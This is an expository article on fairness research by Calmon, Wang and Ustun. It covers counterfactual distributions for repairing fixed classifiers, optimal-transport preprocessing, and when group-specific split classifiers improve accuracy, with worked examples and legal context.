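# Counterfactual distributions and group-specific classifiers in the work of Flavio Calmon, Hao Wang and Berk Ustun

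## Fairness measures and the use of group membership before 2019

Algorithmic fairness research studies machine learning models whose predictions or errors differ between groups of people. Much of it deals with classifiers, which sort people into two classes, such as likely and unlikely to repay a loan. *Repairing without Retraining* (Wang, Ustun and Calmon, 2019) describes a typical case in which a bank enters a new market and finds that its credit score works worse for customers over 60. If the bank bought the score from a vendor, it can see what the model predicts but may lack access to the training data.

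A bank could change the data it feeds to its model for older customers, or fit a separate model for them. Between 2018 and 2021, Flavio Calmon, Hao Wang and colleagues at Harvard University studied both remedies. Both require the bank to use a customer's age when scoring them, and researchers were already arguing over whether a model should do that.

Age is the sensitive attribute here, the trait that defines the groups being compared. In the Harvard papers it is S, with values 0 and 1. These papers also use two terms from American discrimination law with their own meanings. In the 2019 paper, a model has disparate impact when its performance differs between groups. Disparate treatment means that the model uses the sensitive attribute when it makes a prediction.

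The authors cite Barocas and Selbst's law review article *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) for the term "disparate impact", but the legal concept is narrower. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (U.S. Code, *§ 2000e–2*), an employer whose hiring test has a disparate impact can defend it as job related and consistent with business necessity, so a gap between groups opens a case but does not decide it. Disparate treatment in law depends on intent, as in the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case about tests for firefighters. Someone who leaves race out of a rule but deliberately picks a stand-in for it commits disparate treatment in the legal sense but not in the papers' sense.

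The mismatch also runs the other way. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, the credit regulation of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a lender may use age in a statistically sound scoring system if it does not count against applicants of 62 or older. Such a system shows disparate treatment in the technical sense and is lawful. (The law on unintended impact is itself in motion: Morenoff (2026) describes a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 against the established reading of Title VII.)

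### Measuring the gap

Suppose that Y = 1 means a customer would repay, and that the bank lends whenever the model predicts 1. The papers rely mainly on these measures:

- Statistical parity holds when the model gives a positive prediction to the same share of each group.
- The false positive rate is the share of people with a true outcome of 0 for whom the model predicts 1. Here they are customers who get a loan and default.
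- The false negative rate is the share of people with a true outcome of 1 for whom the model predicts 0. Here they are reliable customers whom the bank turns away.
- Equalized odds holds when both error rates are the same in the two groups.

Invented counts for 100 customers in each group show a gap on every one of them:

| | Would repay: approved / refused | Would default: approved / refused | Approval rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |
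|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or younger (S = 1) | 54 / 6 | 4 / 36 | 58% | 10% | 10% |
| Over 60 (S = 0) | 42 / 18 | 8 / 32 | 50% | 20% | 30% |

Statistical parity fails because the approval rates differ by 8 percentage points. Equalized odds requires both error rates to match, and it fails because the false positive rates differ by 10 points and the false negative rates by 20. The two groups are equally creditworthy in this example (60 of every 100 would repay), so the approval gap comes entirely from the model's mistakes.

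A model can also satisfy one measure and violate another. The bank could reach statistical parity by approving 58 of its older customers at random, but it would then lend to about 58% of the defaulters and refuse about 42% of the reliable customers. If the groups repaid at different rates, a perfect model would satisfy equalized odds and violate statistical parity. Which gap matters depends on the harm an error does. In another of the 2019 paper's cases, a rural clinic buys a model that finds bone fractures in x-rays, then discovers that the model has a high false positive rate among patients with a certain physical trait. It would make little sense for the clinic to aim for parity in the number of fractures reported.

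### Blind, coupled and split classifiers

A model can take account of group membership to different degrees. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, mark the differences with formulas for logistic regression. This standard method adds up a person's features, each multiplied by a weight, and turns the sum into a probability with the function logistic(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). With x for the features, w for the weights and s for the group, the classifiers are:

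- group-blind: h(x) = logistic(w·x)
- coupled: h(s, x) = logistic(w·x + w₀s)
- split: hₛ(x) = logistic(wₛ·x), with separate weights for s = 0 and s = 1

A coupled classifier adds the fixed amount w₀ to the sum for everyone in group 1. For yes-or-no decisions, this has the same effect as giving each group its own cutoff. The weight on every feature is still the same for both groups, and only split classifiers let these weights differ. The CFPB commentary on lenders who judge applicants case by case, without a scoring system, gives an example of why different weights might be useful. A short time at the current address may mean something different for an elderly applicant, who may recently have retired and moved. A split model, unlike a coupled model of this form, can give that feature less weight for older applicants.

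A group-blind model does not take group membership as an input, but a developer may still use group membership to train it. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues wanted the blind classifier that performs best on whichever group it serves worse. They trained it to minimize a·L₀(h) + (1 − a)·L₁(h), where L₀ and L₁ are the model's losses on the two groups. They chose the weight a, between 0 and 1, by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on data held out from training. Computing the two losses requires knowing each person's group, but the finished model takes only x as input, so a bank could run it without asking for anyone's group.

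### The dispute over group membership

Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, argued for using a separate model for each group, which they called decoupled classifiers. Their simplest example has one useful feature, x₁. In the majority group, the outcome is positive exactly when x₁ is positive, and in the minority group, exactly when x₁ is negative. The most accurate linear classifier that ignores group membership classifies every member of the majority correctly and every member of the minority incorrectly. Adding group membership as an input does not fix this, because a single linear model still has one weight on x₁ and cannot exceed 50% accuracy on both groups at once. Separate linear models for the two groups classify everyone correctly.

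Dwork and colleagues' algorithm runs an ordinary learning method on each group and keeps several candidate classifiers per group that accept different numbers of people. It then tries the combinations and keeps the one with the lowest joint loss, which the designer defines to trade errors against gaps between groups. With an ideal learner, this finds the best combination on the training data, provided that extra errors never lower the joint loss when the number of acceptances in each group stays the same. A designer breaks this condition by putting more than half the weight on the difference between the groups' error rates. Dwork and colleagues compare this to a teacher who mis-teaches the stronger pupils until their results match those of the weaker ones.

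Splitting the data leaves a small group with few examples to learn from. The remedy in the paper is transfer learning, which here means that each group's model also trains on the other group's data at a reduced weight. The authors tested the method with linear regression on some 45 public datasets. Decoupling lowered the loss on many of them and raised it much less often, but without transfer learning the coupled models did significantly better on a number of datasets. So the gains depended on handling small samples well. The tests also used the first suitable two-valued feature in each dataset as a stand-in for a sensitive attribute, and they are no guide to how much decoupling would help women or older people in particular. Dwork and colleagues left open whether anyone should use decoupled classifiers, and noted that some jurisdictions forbid them for tasks such as hiring. (The 2021 paper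 compares its own measure with their "cost of coupling", the most accuracy that a shared model can lose.)

Other researchers had tried to respect such prohibitions by using group membership only in training. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley called these methods disparate learning processes and argued against them in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017). They used the terms "treatment parity" and "impact parity" for the technical criteria because a model may meet those criteria and still break the law.

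Lipton and colleagues start by assuming that each person's true probability of a positive outcome, given both features and group, is known. The most accurate rule then accepts everyone above 50%. If that rule accepts too few people from one group, the correction that loses the least accuracy is to accept people in that group who fall just below 50% and reject people in the other group who are just above it. This gives each group its own threshold. Lipton and colleagues prove that a rule that ignores group membership but has the same acceptance rates is never more accurate, and is equally accurate only if it makes the same decisions.

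A model that cannot use group membership but has to equalize acceptance rates must infer from the other features which group each person probably belongs to. If those features reveal membership completely, the model can reproduce any rule that uses membership. If they reveal it only in part, some people are treated worse because they resemble the other group. In a simulation by Lipton and colleagues, past hiring depended only on work experience. Men had more experience on average, and women had longer hair. A published disparate learning process brought hiring rates close to equal by favoring applicants with long hair. It rejected short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the old practice would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom the old practice would have rejected.

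The authors looked for the same effect in about 9,000 real applications to a master's program. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so the authors first created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women to rejections. The method then reversed 43 admissions in the held-out half of the applicants. Most of the reversals fell on men, as intended, but five fell on women. Although the correction was meant to help women, these five lost their places because their other features resembled those of male applicants.

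For accuracy, the comparison is less one-sided than the theorem might suggest. Before any correction, women's admission rate in the model's predictions was 71.4% of men's. The disparate learning process raised this to 77.6%, and separate thresholds raised it only slightly further, to 78.3%, with the same accuracy. The larger advantage of thresholds was that they could bring the ratio to about 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than one percentage point, while the other method could not exceed 77.6%. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that this limit comes partly from the particular algorithm, which relies on an approximation, and that their proof assumes full knowledge of the probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

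Whether the benefits of blindness outweigh its drawbacks remains an open question. In American hiring, designers are not entirely free to choose, since the U.S. Code bars employers from using different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests, the approach the theorem supports. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) extended the criticism of blind methods, warning that deploying them could worsen the injustices they are meant to correct.

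### The direction of discrimination

In *On the Direction of Discrimination*, the Harvard group of Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2018) started instead with an existing blind model and asked which features account for the disparity in its output. They defined disparate impact more narrowly than in 2019, as any difference between the two groups' distributions of predictions, whether or not the predictions are right. Since the model treats people with the same features the same way, such a difference can arise only if the groups' feature distributions, P₀ and P₁, differ. These distributions describe how common each combination of features is within each group.

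They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard quantity in information theory that is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The divergence can also be applied to the features, so their objective combines two aims with adjustable weights, bringing group 0's predictions closer to group 1's and doing the same for its features.

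To find out what drives the gap, the authors imagine a slightly different group 0. They replace P₀(x) with

P₀(x)·(1 + εf(x)),

where ε is a small positive number and f assigns a value to every combination of features. People with a positive f become a little more common in the group and people with a negative f a little rarer. The average of f over the group must be zero, so that the probabilities still add up to one, and its variance must be one, so that different choices of f are comparable. The f that shrinks the objective fastest is the correction function.

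Wang and colleagues derived a formula for it with two parts. The first depends on the odds that a person with features x belongs to group 0, and it brings the groups' features closer together. The second is a linear function of the model's score, and it brings their predictions closer together. An analyst therefore needs only the existing model and a second model that predicts group membership from the features. The analyst does not have to estimate the full joint distribution of features, groups and predictions, which is difficult when there are many features.

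They tested this on the COMPAS dataset, records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, published by the news organization ProPublica. The cleaned data included 3,175 African American and 2,103 white defendants. A logistic regression that did not use race predicted rearrest within two years from age, sex, charge degree, number of prior offenses and length of stay. Its average score was 0.543 for African American defendants and 0.438 for white defendants, a divergence of about 0.022 nats. The correction function was lowest for African American men under 25 with more than three priors and a felony charge, and highest for women over 45 with no priors and a misdemeanor charge. It varied strongly with the number of priors but hardly at all with length of stay.

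The authors concluded that the model may be using prior offenses to discriminate. The evidence for this is weak because, as they point out, prior offenses also predict rearrest in these data, and a measure that ignores true outcomes cannot distinguish a useful predictor from an unfair one. They also fitted both models on the entire dataset and did not change any predictions, so the experiment demonstrates a method of diagnosis but does not test a repair.

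In the 2019 paper, Wang and colleagues reused the perturbation formula unchanged and kept the divergence measure under the name "distribution alignment". They added measures that do depend on true outcomes, including the false positive and false negative rates. They also applied the perturbation repeatedly instead of once, until the disparity stopped falling, and called the result a counterfactual distribution.

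## 2019: repairing a fixed classifier by altering its input data

In *Repairing without Retraining*, Wang and colleagues designed a repair for organizations that can query a model but cannot change it, like the bank with its purchased credit score. The organization needs a labeled sample from the population where it uses the model, with each person's features, group and true outcome. A hospital that has bought a model for predicting readmissions could assemble this sample from its own records. The bank with older customers would find this harder, because it has to wait until borrowers repay or default and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

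The target group (S = 0) is the one with the less favorable value of the chosen measure, and the baseline group (S = 1) is the other. A disparity metric, M, is the gap between them, such as the target group's false positive rate minus the baseline group's. If the model, the baseline group and the relation between features and outcomes all stay the same, M depends only on the target group's feature distribution, P₀. Wang and colleagues define a counterfactual distribution, Q, as any distribution of the target group's features that makes |M(Q)| as small as possible. (Economists use the same term for hypothetical outcomes, such as the wages young workers would earn with older workers' qualifications.)

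### Why copying the other group can fail

The obvious candidate for Q is the baseline group's own distribution, P₁. Wang and colleagues give a small example in which this makes the gap worse. It has two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, and a model that predicts 1 whenever x₂ = 1, which is the most accurate rule for the baseline group. Their formulas give these percentages:

| (x₁, x₂) | Prediction | Share of target group (P₀) | Share of baseline group (P₁) | Share under Q | Chance that Y = 1, target | Chance that Y = 1, baseline |
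|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 8% | 45% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 72% | 5% | 41% | 88% | 27% |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2% | 45% | 9% | 12% | 73% |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 18% | 5% | 0% | 50% | 95% |

The last two columns are the groups' labeling functions, which give the probability of a positive outcome for each combination of features. A person with x₂ = 1 is more likely to have a positive outcome in the baseline group and less likely in the target group. The false positive rate is 46.1% in the target group and 21.0% in the baseline group, a gap of 25.1 points. If the target group had the baseline group's distribution of features, 45% of its members would fall in the row (0, 1), where the model predicts 1 and 88% of them have a true outcome of 0. The gap would then rise to 43.6 points, while under Q it is 0.0.

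Wang and colleagues prove that if a gap remains under a counterfactual distribution, the two labeling functions must differ. If they were the same, copying P₁ would make the groups identical and close the gap. They offer this result as a way to detect disparities that no change in the features can resolve, and as a possible reason to treat the groups differently. The converse is false, since in their example the gap disappears even though the labeling functions differ sharply.

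The test also has less power than the proof suggests. Shifting the group toward features that the model classifies as positive, or toward ones it classifies as negative, can bring its false positive rate to almost any level, so a zero gap is nearly always possible in theory. The same is true of the false negative rate and statistical parity. In the example, however, the test would detect a real obstacle to closing the gap in the false discovery rate, the share of positive predictions that are wrong. This rate is 24.7% for the baseline group, but it cannot fall below 50% for the target group, because at least half of the people in both rows with x₂ = 1 have a true outcome of 0.

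### Finding a counterfactual distribution

The search starts from the target group's actual distribution and changes it in small steps. To choose each step, Wang and colleagues use an influence function:

ψ(x) = lim (ε → 0) [M((1 − ε)P₀ + εδₓ) − M(P₀)] / ε

Here δₓ is the distribution in which everyone has the features x, so ψ(x) is the rate at which the gap grows as people with those features become more common in the group.

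The steps have the form that the group introduced in 2018, P₀(x)(1 + εf(x)), where f has mean zero and variance one. For a small ε, such a step changes the gap by ε times the average of f(x)ψ(x) over the target group. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is lowest when f is proportional to −ψ, so −ψ is the direction of steepest descent. For the false positive rate, the influence function is

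ψ(x) = (1 − y₀(x)) · (h(x) − r) / (1 − μ),

where h(x) is the model's prediction, y₀(x) is the target group's labeling function, r is its false positive rate and μ is the share of the group with a true outcome of 1. The analyst has to estimate y₀ by training a second model on the target group's labeled data, and can compute r and μ by counting.

In the example, ψ is about 2.0 for (0, 1) and 1.2 for (1, 1), where the model predicts 1. It is −0.2 for (1, 0) and −1.0 for (0, 0). The first step therefore makes people with x₂ = 1 rarer, especially those with x₁ = 0, whose true outcome is usually 0.

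The full procedure works on a sample of people:

1. Give everyone in the target group a weight of 1.
2. Compute ψ for each person and multiply the person's weight by 1 − εψ.
3. Draw a new sample of the same size, favoring people with larger weights.
4. Measure the gap in the new sample, and repeat from step 2 until it stops falling.

On one synthetic dataset, this took 50 rounds. For equalized odds, an analyst can use a weighted sum of the influence functions for the two error rates, but a positive gap in one rate could then cancel a negative gap in the other.

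More than one distribution may close the gap, and the procedure finds only one. It would not find the Q in the table above, because that Q raises the share of people at (0, 1) from 2% to 9%, while the formula lowers that share at every step. An analyst who uses a counterfactual distribution to explain the disparity may therefore have only one of several possible explanations.

### Turning the distribution into a repair

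The bank can change its older customers' data before sending it to the model. Wang and colleagues build a preprocessor that alters the target group's features so that their distribution is Q, and leaves everyone else's data unchanged.

Many preprocessors would produce Q, and the authors choose the one that alters people's features least. This is an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Let pᵢ be the share of the target group with features xᵢ, let qⱼ be the share that should have features xⱼ, and let Cᵢⱼ be the cost of changing xᵢ to xⱼ. A linear program then finds the amounts tᵢⱼ to move:

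minimize Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼtᵢⱼ, subject to Σⱼ tᵢⱼ = pᵢ, Σᵢ tᵢⱼ = qⱼ and tᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

A person with features xᵢ receives the features xⱼ with probability tᵢⱼ/pᵢ. In the two-feature example, 18% of the target group has the features (1, 1). One of the optimal plans moves 7 percentage points of the group from there to (0, 1), where the model still predicts 1, and the other 11 to (0, 0), where it predicts 0. The model accepted all of these people before the repair, and each now has a 39% chance of acceptance.

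The linear program covers only combinations of features that appear in the sample, and a new customer may have a different combination. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) addresses this problem for an older kind of repair, which moves all groups to a common distribution. The code for the 2019 paper, *ctfdist*, is on the GitHub account ustunb. It accepts any binary classifier and relies on a commercial solver for the linear program.

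Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed changing both groups' data to follow a common distribution halfway between them. In their invented example, women average 550 on the SAT and men 400, and after the repair both average 475. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 both end up with 625 because they have the same rank within their own groups. Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, extended the method to several features at once. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, removed information about race from criminal records before training a model to predict rearrest. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) describes the halfway point as widely adopted.

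If both groups have the same distribution of features, every model that uses only those features satisfies statistical parity. But this doesn't guarantee equal error rates, and moving both groups to a common distribution lowers some people's scores to raise others'. Wang and colleagues leave the baseline group's data unchanged and can target differences in error rates. In *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport*, Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues (2020) listed the paper by Wang and colleagues as one of two exceptions to the use of input transport for a strong form of statistical parity. However, each repair fits only one model and one measure, so the bank has to compute a new repair if the vendor updates the model.

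### The experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the repair on the COMPAS records and on the adult dataset, which records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. They trained a logistic regression on 30% of each dataset, used 50% to find the counterfactual distribution and kept 20% for evaluation. The data used to train the model therefore came from the same population as the data used to repair it. They acknowledge that this may not hold in practice, and the experiments do not test the case of a bank entering a new market.

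In the table below, the value for statistical parity is the share of people who receive a negative prediction. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random person with a true outcome of 1 above a random person with a true outcome of 0. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

| Dataset and measure | Target group | Baseline value | Target value, before → after | Gap in points, before → after | Target group's AUC, before → after |
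|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult, statistical parity | women | 69.6% | 87.4% → 68.8% | 17.8 → −0.7 | 0.895 → 0.758 |
| adult, false negatives | women | 47.8% | 63.9% → 48.3% | 16.1 → 0.4 | 0.895 → 0.880 |
| adult, false positives | men | 2.1% | 11.9% → 2.3% | 9.8 → 0.2 | 0.829 → 0.714 |
| compas, statistical parity | white | 51.4% | 59.4% → 53.3% | 7.9 → 1.8 | 0.704 → 0.667 |
| compas, false negatives | white | 35.0% | 48.7% → 43.9% | 13.7 → 8.8 | 0.704 → 0.699 |
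| compas, false positives | non-white | 19.0% | 27.8% → 16.0% | 8.7 → −2.9 | 0.732 → 0.680 |

The repair nearly closed all three gaps on adult and was less precise on compas. The abstract says that it works "without a significant drop in accuracy", which seems inconsistent with the last column. For statistical parity and false positives on adult, the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing within the target group. The loss was smallest for false negatives on compas, where the repair was least successful. Only the repair of women's false negatives on adult nearly closed the gap with little loss.

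Logistic regression produces scores, so a simpler remedy, lowering the cutoff for women, could also have equalized the share of positive predictions in these experiments. The AUC for women would have stayed at 0.895, because a cutoff does not change how the model ranks them. Lipton and colleagues defended this remedy, but the 2019 paper does not compare the preprocessor with it. A buyer whose model returns only yes or no cannot adjust the cutoff.

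### True outcomes after the repair

When the search procedure resamples people, they keep both their features and their true outcomes. The preprocessor gives people new features but cannot change their outcomes. A customer who is going to default will do so whatever data the bank sends to the model. This is harmless for statistical parity, which does not depend on true outcomes, but it means that a zero gap in error rates under Q does not guarantee a zero gap after the repair.

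The repair in the two-feature example can be checked exactly, though the paper does not do this. Several transport plans share the lowest cost. Depending on the plan, the target group's false positive rate after the repair is between 19.3% and 22.5%, compared with 21.0% for the baseline group. The remaining gap is therefore at most about 1.7 points, down from 25.1 points before the repair.

The damage to correct predictions is more serious. Before the repair, the model correctly classifies about 12% of the target group's members whose true outcome is 1, compared with 92% in the baseline group. After the repair, it correctly classifies only 5–6% of them. The repair nearly equalizes one error rate but worsens the other, which was already far more unequal.

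The unchanged outcomes may also account for part of the 8.8-point gap left in the COMPAS test of false negatives. They cannot be the only cause of such gaps, since the COMPAS test of statistical parity still left 1.8 points.

### Who benefits

Wang, Ustun and Calmon give three ethical arguments for their repair. It affects only one group, it benefits that group on average, and it therefore gives people a reason to reveal their sensitive attribute. The second argument depends on how the prediction is used. On the adult dataset, repairing false positives makes the model less likely to misclassify a low-income man as a high earner. That helps him if a high-income prediction could trigger a tax audit, but hurts him if it could get him a loan.

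The COMPAS results are harder to defend on this ground. If a positive prediction means rearrest, as in the group's 2018 study, two of the three repairs make the model flag more white defendants as likely to be rearrested. Those defendants would have a reason to conceal their race. In the bank's case, lowering false positives among customers over 60 means refusing more of them, including some who would have repaid. In the United States, this might also break the CFPB's rule on credit applicants aged 62 or older.

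A further objection is that the preprocessor gives the model false information about people. In the adult dataset, 18% of women are married, compared with 63% of men. Under the counterfactual distribution for statistical parity, the figure for women is 39%, so the preprocessor lists some unmarried women as married. It also raises the share of women with a master's degree or doctorate from 6% to 13%, although only 7% of men have one.

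Wang and colleagues respond that a user can set a very high transport cost for changes to attributes such as marital status. Even then, the linear program would have to change 21 in every 100 women from unmarried to married, because it must reproduce Q exactly and Q contains that many more married women than the real population does. High costs could prevent only the changes beyond those 21. To rule out false marriages, the user would have to keep marital status fixed during the search for Q.

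Wang, Ustun and Calmon also acknowledge that the method requires data on the sensitive attribute, which may infringe on privacy, and that its decisions are partly random, so a rejected loan applicant could apply again and get a different answer. They argue that the randomness affects only the target group and improves its outcomes, but this again assumes that a repair is a benefit. They also suggest that users can add a constraint to the linear program so that people with similar features face similar odds.

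### Later repairs of fixed models

For a yes-or-no decision, altered features affect the outcome only by changing the prediction. A rule that sees a person's real features and group could get the same results without false data by randomizing the decision directly. Many recent methods likewise adjust the model's outputs rather than its inputs. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives a reason similar to the 2019 paper's: vendors retrain on their own schedule, and an online service may return predictions without revealing how it made them. The study evaluates separate cutoffs for each group. *FairPOT* (2025) uses optimal transport to move the groups' scores only partway together, so that the user can balance fairness against AUC.

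*CAFP* (2026) still alters the input, but only by flipping the sensitive attribute. It runs the model on a person's data with and without the flip, then averages the two predictions. This can remove the attribute's direct effect, but it has no effect on a model that never receives the attribute, which is the main case in the 2019 paper. Other methods edit the model itself. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) includes work that reduces bias by removing components of large language models, which requires access to the model's internals.

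*Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) also adjusts a trained model's outputs with a linear program, but it is closer to the question of who benefits because it judges fairness by how happy each group is with its outcomes. In one of its examples, a lender approves two groups at the same rate, but one group receives far less credit in total.

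## 2020 and 2021: when a separate model for each group is more accurate

An organization that trains its own models can fit a separate one for each group, as Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues had proposed in 2017, instead of altering anyone's data. In *To Split or Not to Split*, Wang and colleagues asked when this makes predictions more accurate, and by how much. They began with an idealized organization that can use any classifier and knows both groups' labeling functions and feature distributions exactly, as if it had unlimited data. This excludes the practical difficulties of training, so any remaining advantage comes from using group membership.

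### The benefit-of-splitting

Let Lₛ(h) be the loss of a classifier h on group s. The benefit-of-splitting is

min over h of max{L₀(h), L₁(h)} − max{min over h of L₀(h), min over h of L₁(h)}.

The first term is the worst-off group's loss under the best group-blind classifier, and the second is the worst-off group's loss under the best split classifiers. The difference cannot be negative, because using the best group-blind classifier for both groups counts as a pair of split classifiers.

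In the main theorem, the loss is the average over group s of |h(X) − yₛ(X)|, the distance between the prediction and the true probability of a positive outcome. Split classifiers can match the two labeling functions exactly, which makes the second term zero, so the benefit equals the blind classifier's loss on the group it serves worse. This loss leaves out errors due to chance. A model that predicts 60% for people of whom 60% turn out positive has zero loss, although any yes-or-no forecast for them would often be wrong.

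The authors also defined a version that averages the loss over the whole population, but they preferred to judge by the worst-off group because a large error for a small group barely changes the average. Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients belong to group 0 and 95% to group 1. Every patient in group 0 has a 20% chance of a disease, every patient in group 1 has a 60% chance, and the groups are alike in all their other features. The blind model with the lowest average loss predicts 60% for everyone, which is exactly right for group 1 but 40 percentage points too high for group 0. Its average loss is only 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, so splitting seems to gain almost nothing.

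Wang and colleagues proved that this holds in general. The population-average benefit is at most the minority's share of the population multiplied by the average disagreement between the two labeling functions within the minority. If the minority is small enough, this benefit is close to zero even when the blind model is very inaccurate for the minority. The worst-off version does not depend on group size. Under this version, the blind model in the clinic predicts 40% for everyone, which is 20 points off for both groups, and the benefit of splitting is 0.2.

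The worst-off version can also miss gains when models are imperfect. If a blind model has error rates of 30% and 20% on two groups, and separate models would leave the first at 30% but lower the second to 5%, the benefit-of-splitting is zero even though the second group would be much better off.

### Disagreement and similarity

Theorem 1 bounds the benefit from above and below. It uses these quantities:

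- dₛ is the average of |y₁(x) − y₀(x)| over group s, which measures how far the labeling functions disagree.
- rₛ is the root mean square of the same differences.
- T is the total variation distance between the feature distributions P₀ and P₁. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.
- mₛ is Marton's divergence of the other group's feature distribution from group s's, which also runs from 0 to 1.

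The upper bound is

benefit ≤ min{ ½·max(d₀, d₁), min(r₀, r₁)·√(1 − T) }.

Each part of it comes from trying a particular blind classifier. One such classifier predicts the midpoint of the two labeling functions, so it is off by half their disagreement. Another predicts (P₀y₀ + P₁y₁)/(P₀ + P₁), which is closer to the labeling function of whichever group has more people with features x. This second classifier becomes more accurate as the two groups overlap less.

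The lower bound is

benefit ≥ ½·max over s of (dₛ − rₛmₛ).

Splitting therefore helps most when the labeling functions differ and the feature distributions are similar. The clinic's numbers illustrate this. In the third row of the table, the model uses one yes-or-no feature, which 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 have.

| Chance of disease, group 0 / group 1 | Feature distributions | Best blind prediction | Benefit |
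|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% | any | 20% | 0 |
| 20% / 60% | identical | 40% | 0.2 |
| 20% / 60% | partly overlapping | 20% with the feature, 60% without it | 0.08 |
| 20% / 60% | no overlap | 20% or 60%, depending on the features | 0 |

If the labeling functions are equal, a blind model can use the shared function to classify everyone correctly. If the groups' features do not overlap, a blind model can infer each person's group from them and make the same predictions as split models. A benefit of zero from splitting therefore does not show that a blind model keeps group membership out of its decisions.

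In the third row, the blind model treats everyone with the feature as a member of group 0. It is wrong by 40 points for the 20% of each group who look like the other group, which gives a loss of 0.08. Theorem 1 only bounds the benefit between about 0.07 and 0.20. The authors call their bounds sharp because the bounds match the true value in extreme cases like the other three rows, but they can be loose between those extremes. The paper also gives an exact formula for use when the distributions are known.

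The second row is an impossibility result for blind models. When the two groups' rates are 20% and 60%, any single prediction must be at least 20 points off for one of them. More data cannot help, since the organization already knows the distributions, and neither can a richer model, since the theory already allows every possible function. A new feature could help. If a blood test explained why one group has more disease, the labeling functions would agree once the model had the test result, and the benefit of separate models would disappear. The limit therefore applies to a particular set of features, and a large benefit may be a reason to look for better ones.

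The pattern is the same for squared error and Kullback–Leibler divergence loss. It also fits Wang, Ustun and Calmon's 2019 result that a gap can remain under a counterfactual distribution only if the groups' labeling functions differ.

### Computing the benefit for false errors

For medical diagnosis, the authors considered a different loss, the false error rate, which is the larger of a group's false positive and false negative rates. A low average error is not enough because a missed diagnosis can delay treatment and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment.

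Whether splitting helps can depend on the choice of measure. In the second row of the table, the features carry no information about who is ill within either group. Any classifier that flags a share q of patients then has a false positive rate of q and a false negative rate of 1 − q. The best possible false error rate is therefore 50% with or without splitting, and the benefit of splitting falls from 0.2 to 0 under this measure.

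Computing this version directly would mean searching through every possible classifier, but Theorem 2 makes it enough to search for a few weights. A blind classifier has four error rates, a false positive rate and a false negative rate in each group. The largest of the four equals their largest possible weighted average, so the problem becomes a contest in which one side picks the classifier and the other picks four weights that add up to 1. Ky Fan's min-max theorem, a classical result, allows the two sides to move in the opposite order without changing the outcome.

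Once the weights are fixed, the best classifier is easy to write down. Let aₛ be the weight on group s's false positive rate and bₛ the weight on its false negative rate. For someone with features x, the net cost of predicting 1 is

c(x) = Σₛ Pr(S = s | x) · [ aₛ(1 − yₛ(x)) / Pr(Y = 0, S = s) − bₛyₛ(x) / Pr(Y = 1, S = s) ],

and the best classifier predicts 1 wherever c(x) is negative. Its weighted error is b₀ + b₁ plus the average of min{0, c(X)}. The weights that make this as large as possible give the blind classifier's false error rate. A similar problem, with two weights for each group, gives the rate for split classifiers. Both are small convex programs, which standard methods solve reliably.

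With real data, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Train one model to predict group membership from the features, and one model per group to predict the outcome.
2. Start with equal weights on the four error rates.
3. Draw a random person from each group and use them to estimate the error rates under the current weights.
4. Shift weight toward the largest error rates, and repeat from step 3.
5. Do the same for each group alone, and subtract the worse group's result from the blind one.

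Wang and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with two features and 10,000 people per group. An angle θ controls both the feature distributions and the lines that separate positive from negative outcomes. As θ changes, the two groups' lines rotate in opposite directions. At θ = 0 the groups are identical and the true benefit is 0. At θ = π/2 they have the same features but opposite outcomes, and the benefit is 0.5. Given the exact probabilities, the procedure recovered the true benefit across the range of θ. With estimated probabilities, it still came closer than training blind and split classifiers and comparing their errors.

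The test somewhat favors the procedure because it used linear models to estimate labeling functions that were in fact linear. At intermediate angles, the best blind classifier divides the space into wedges that logistic regression cannot represent, so the direct comparison was bound to be inaccurate there.

*The Impact of Split Classifiers on Group Fairness*, a short 2021 conference paper by Wang, Hsu and colleagues, presents these two theorems. It leaves out the experiments and the part of the theory about the limited kinds of model that people train in practice.

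### The effect of the model class

In practice, an organization picks a type of model, such as logistic regression, and looks for the best one of that type, so the benefit-of-splitting depends on the type it picks. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature x that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered at −μ in group 0 and at μ in group 1. Outcomes are positive when x is above −μ in group 0 and below μ in group 1.

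A model with one cutoff can classify either group perfectly, but no single cutoff is more than 50% accurate on both, so the benefit of splitting is 1/2. A model that predicts 1 on an interval can use the range from −μ to μ for everyone. At μ = 1 this misclassifies about 2.3% of each group, and the error approaches zero as the groups move apart. The benefit of splitting was large because models with one cutoff were too limited. Someone who sees a benefit like this could try a slightly more flexible blind model before using separate ones.

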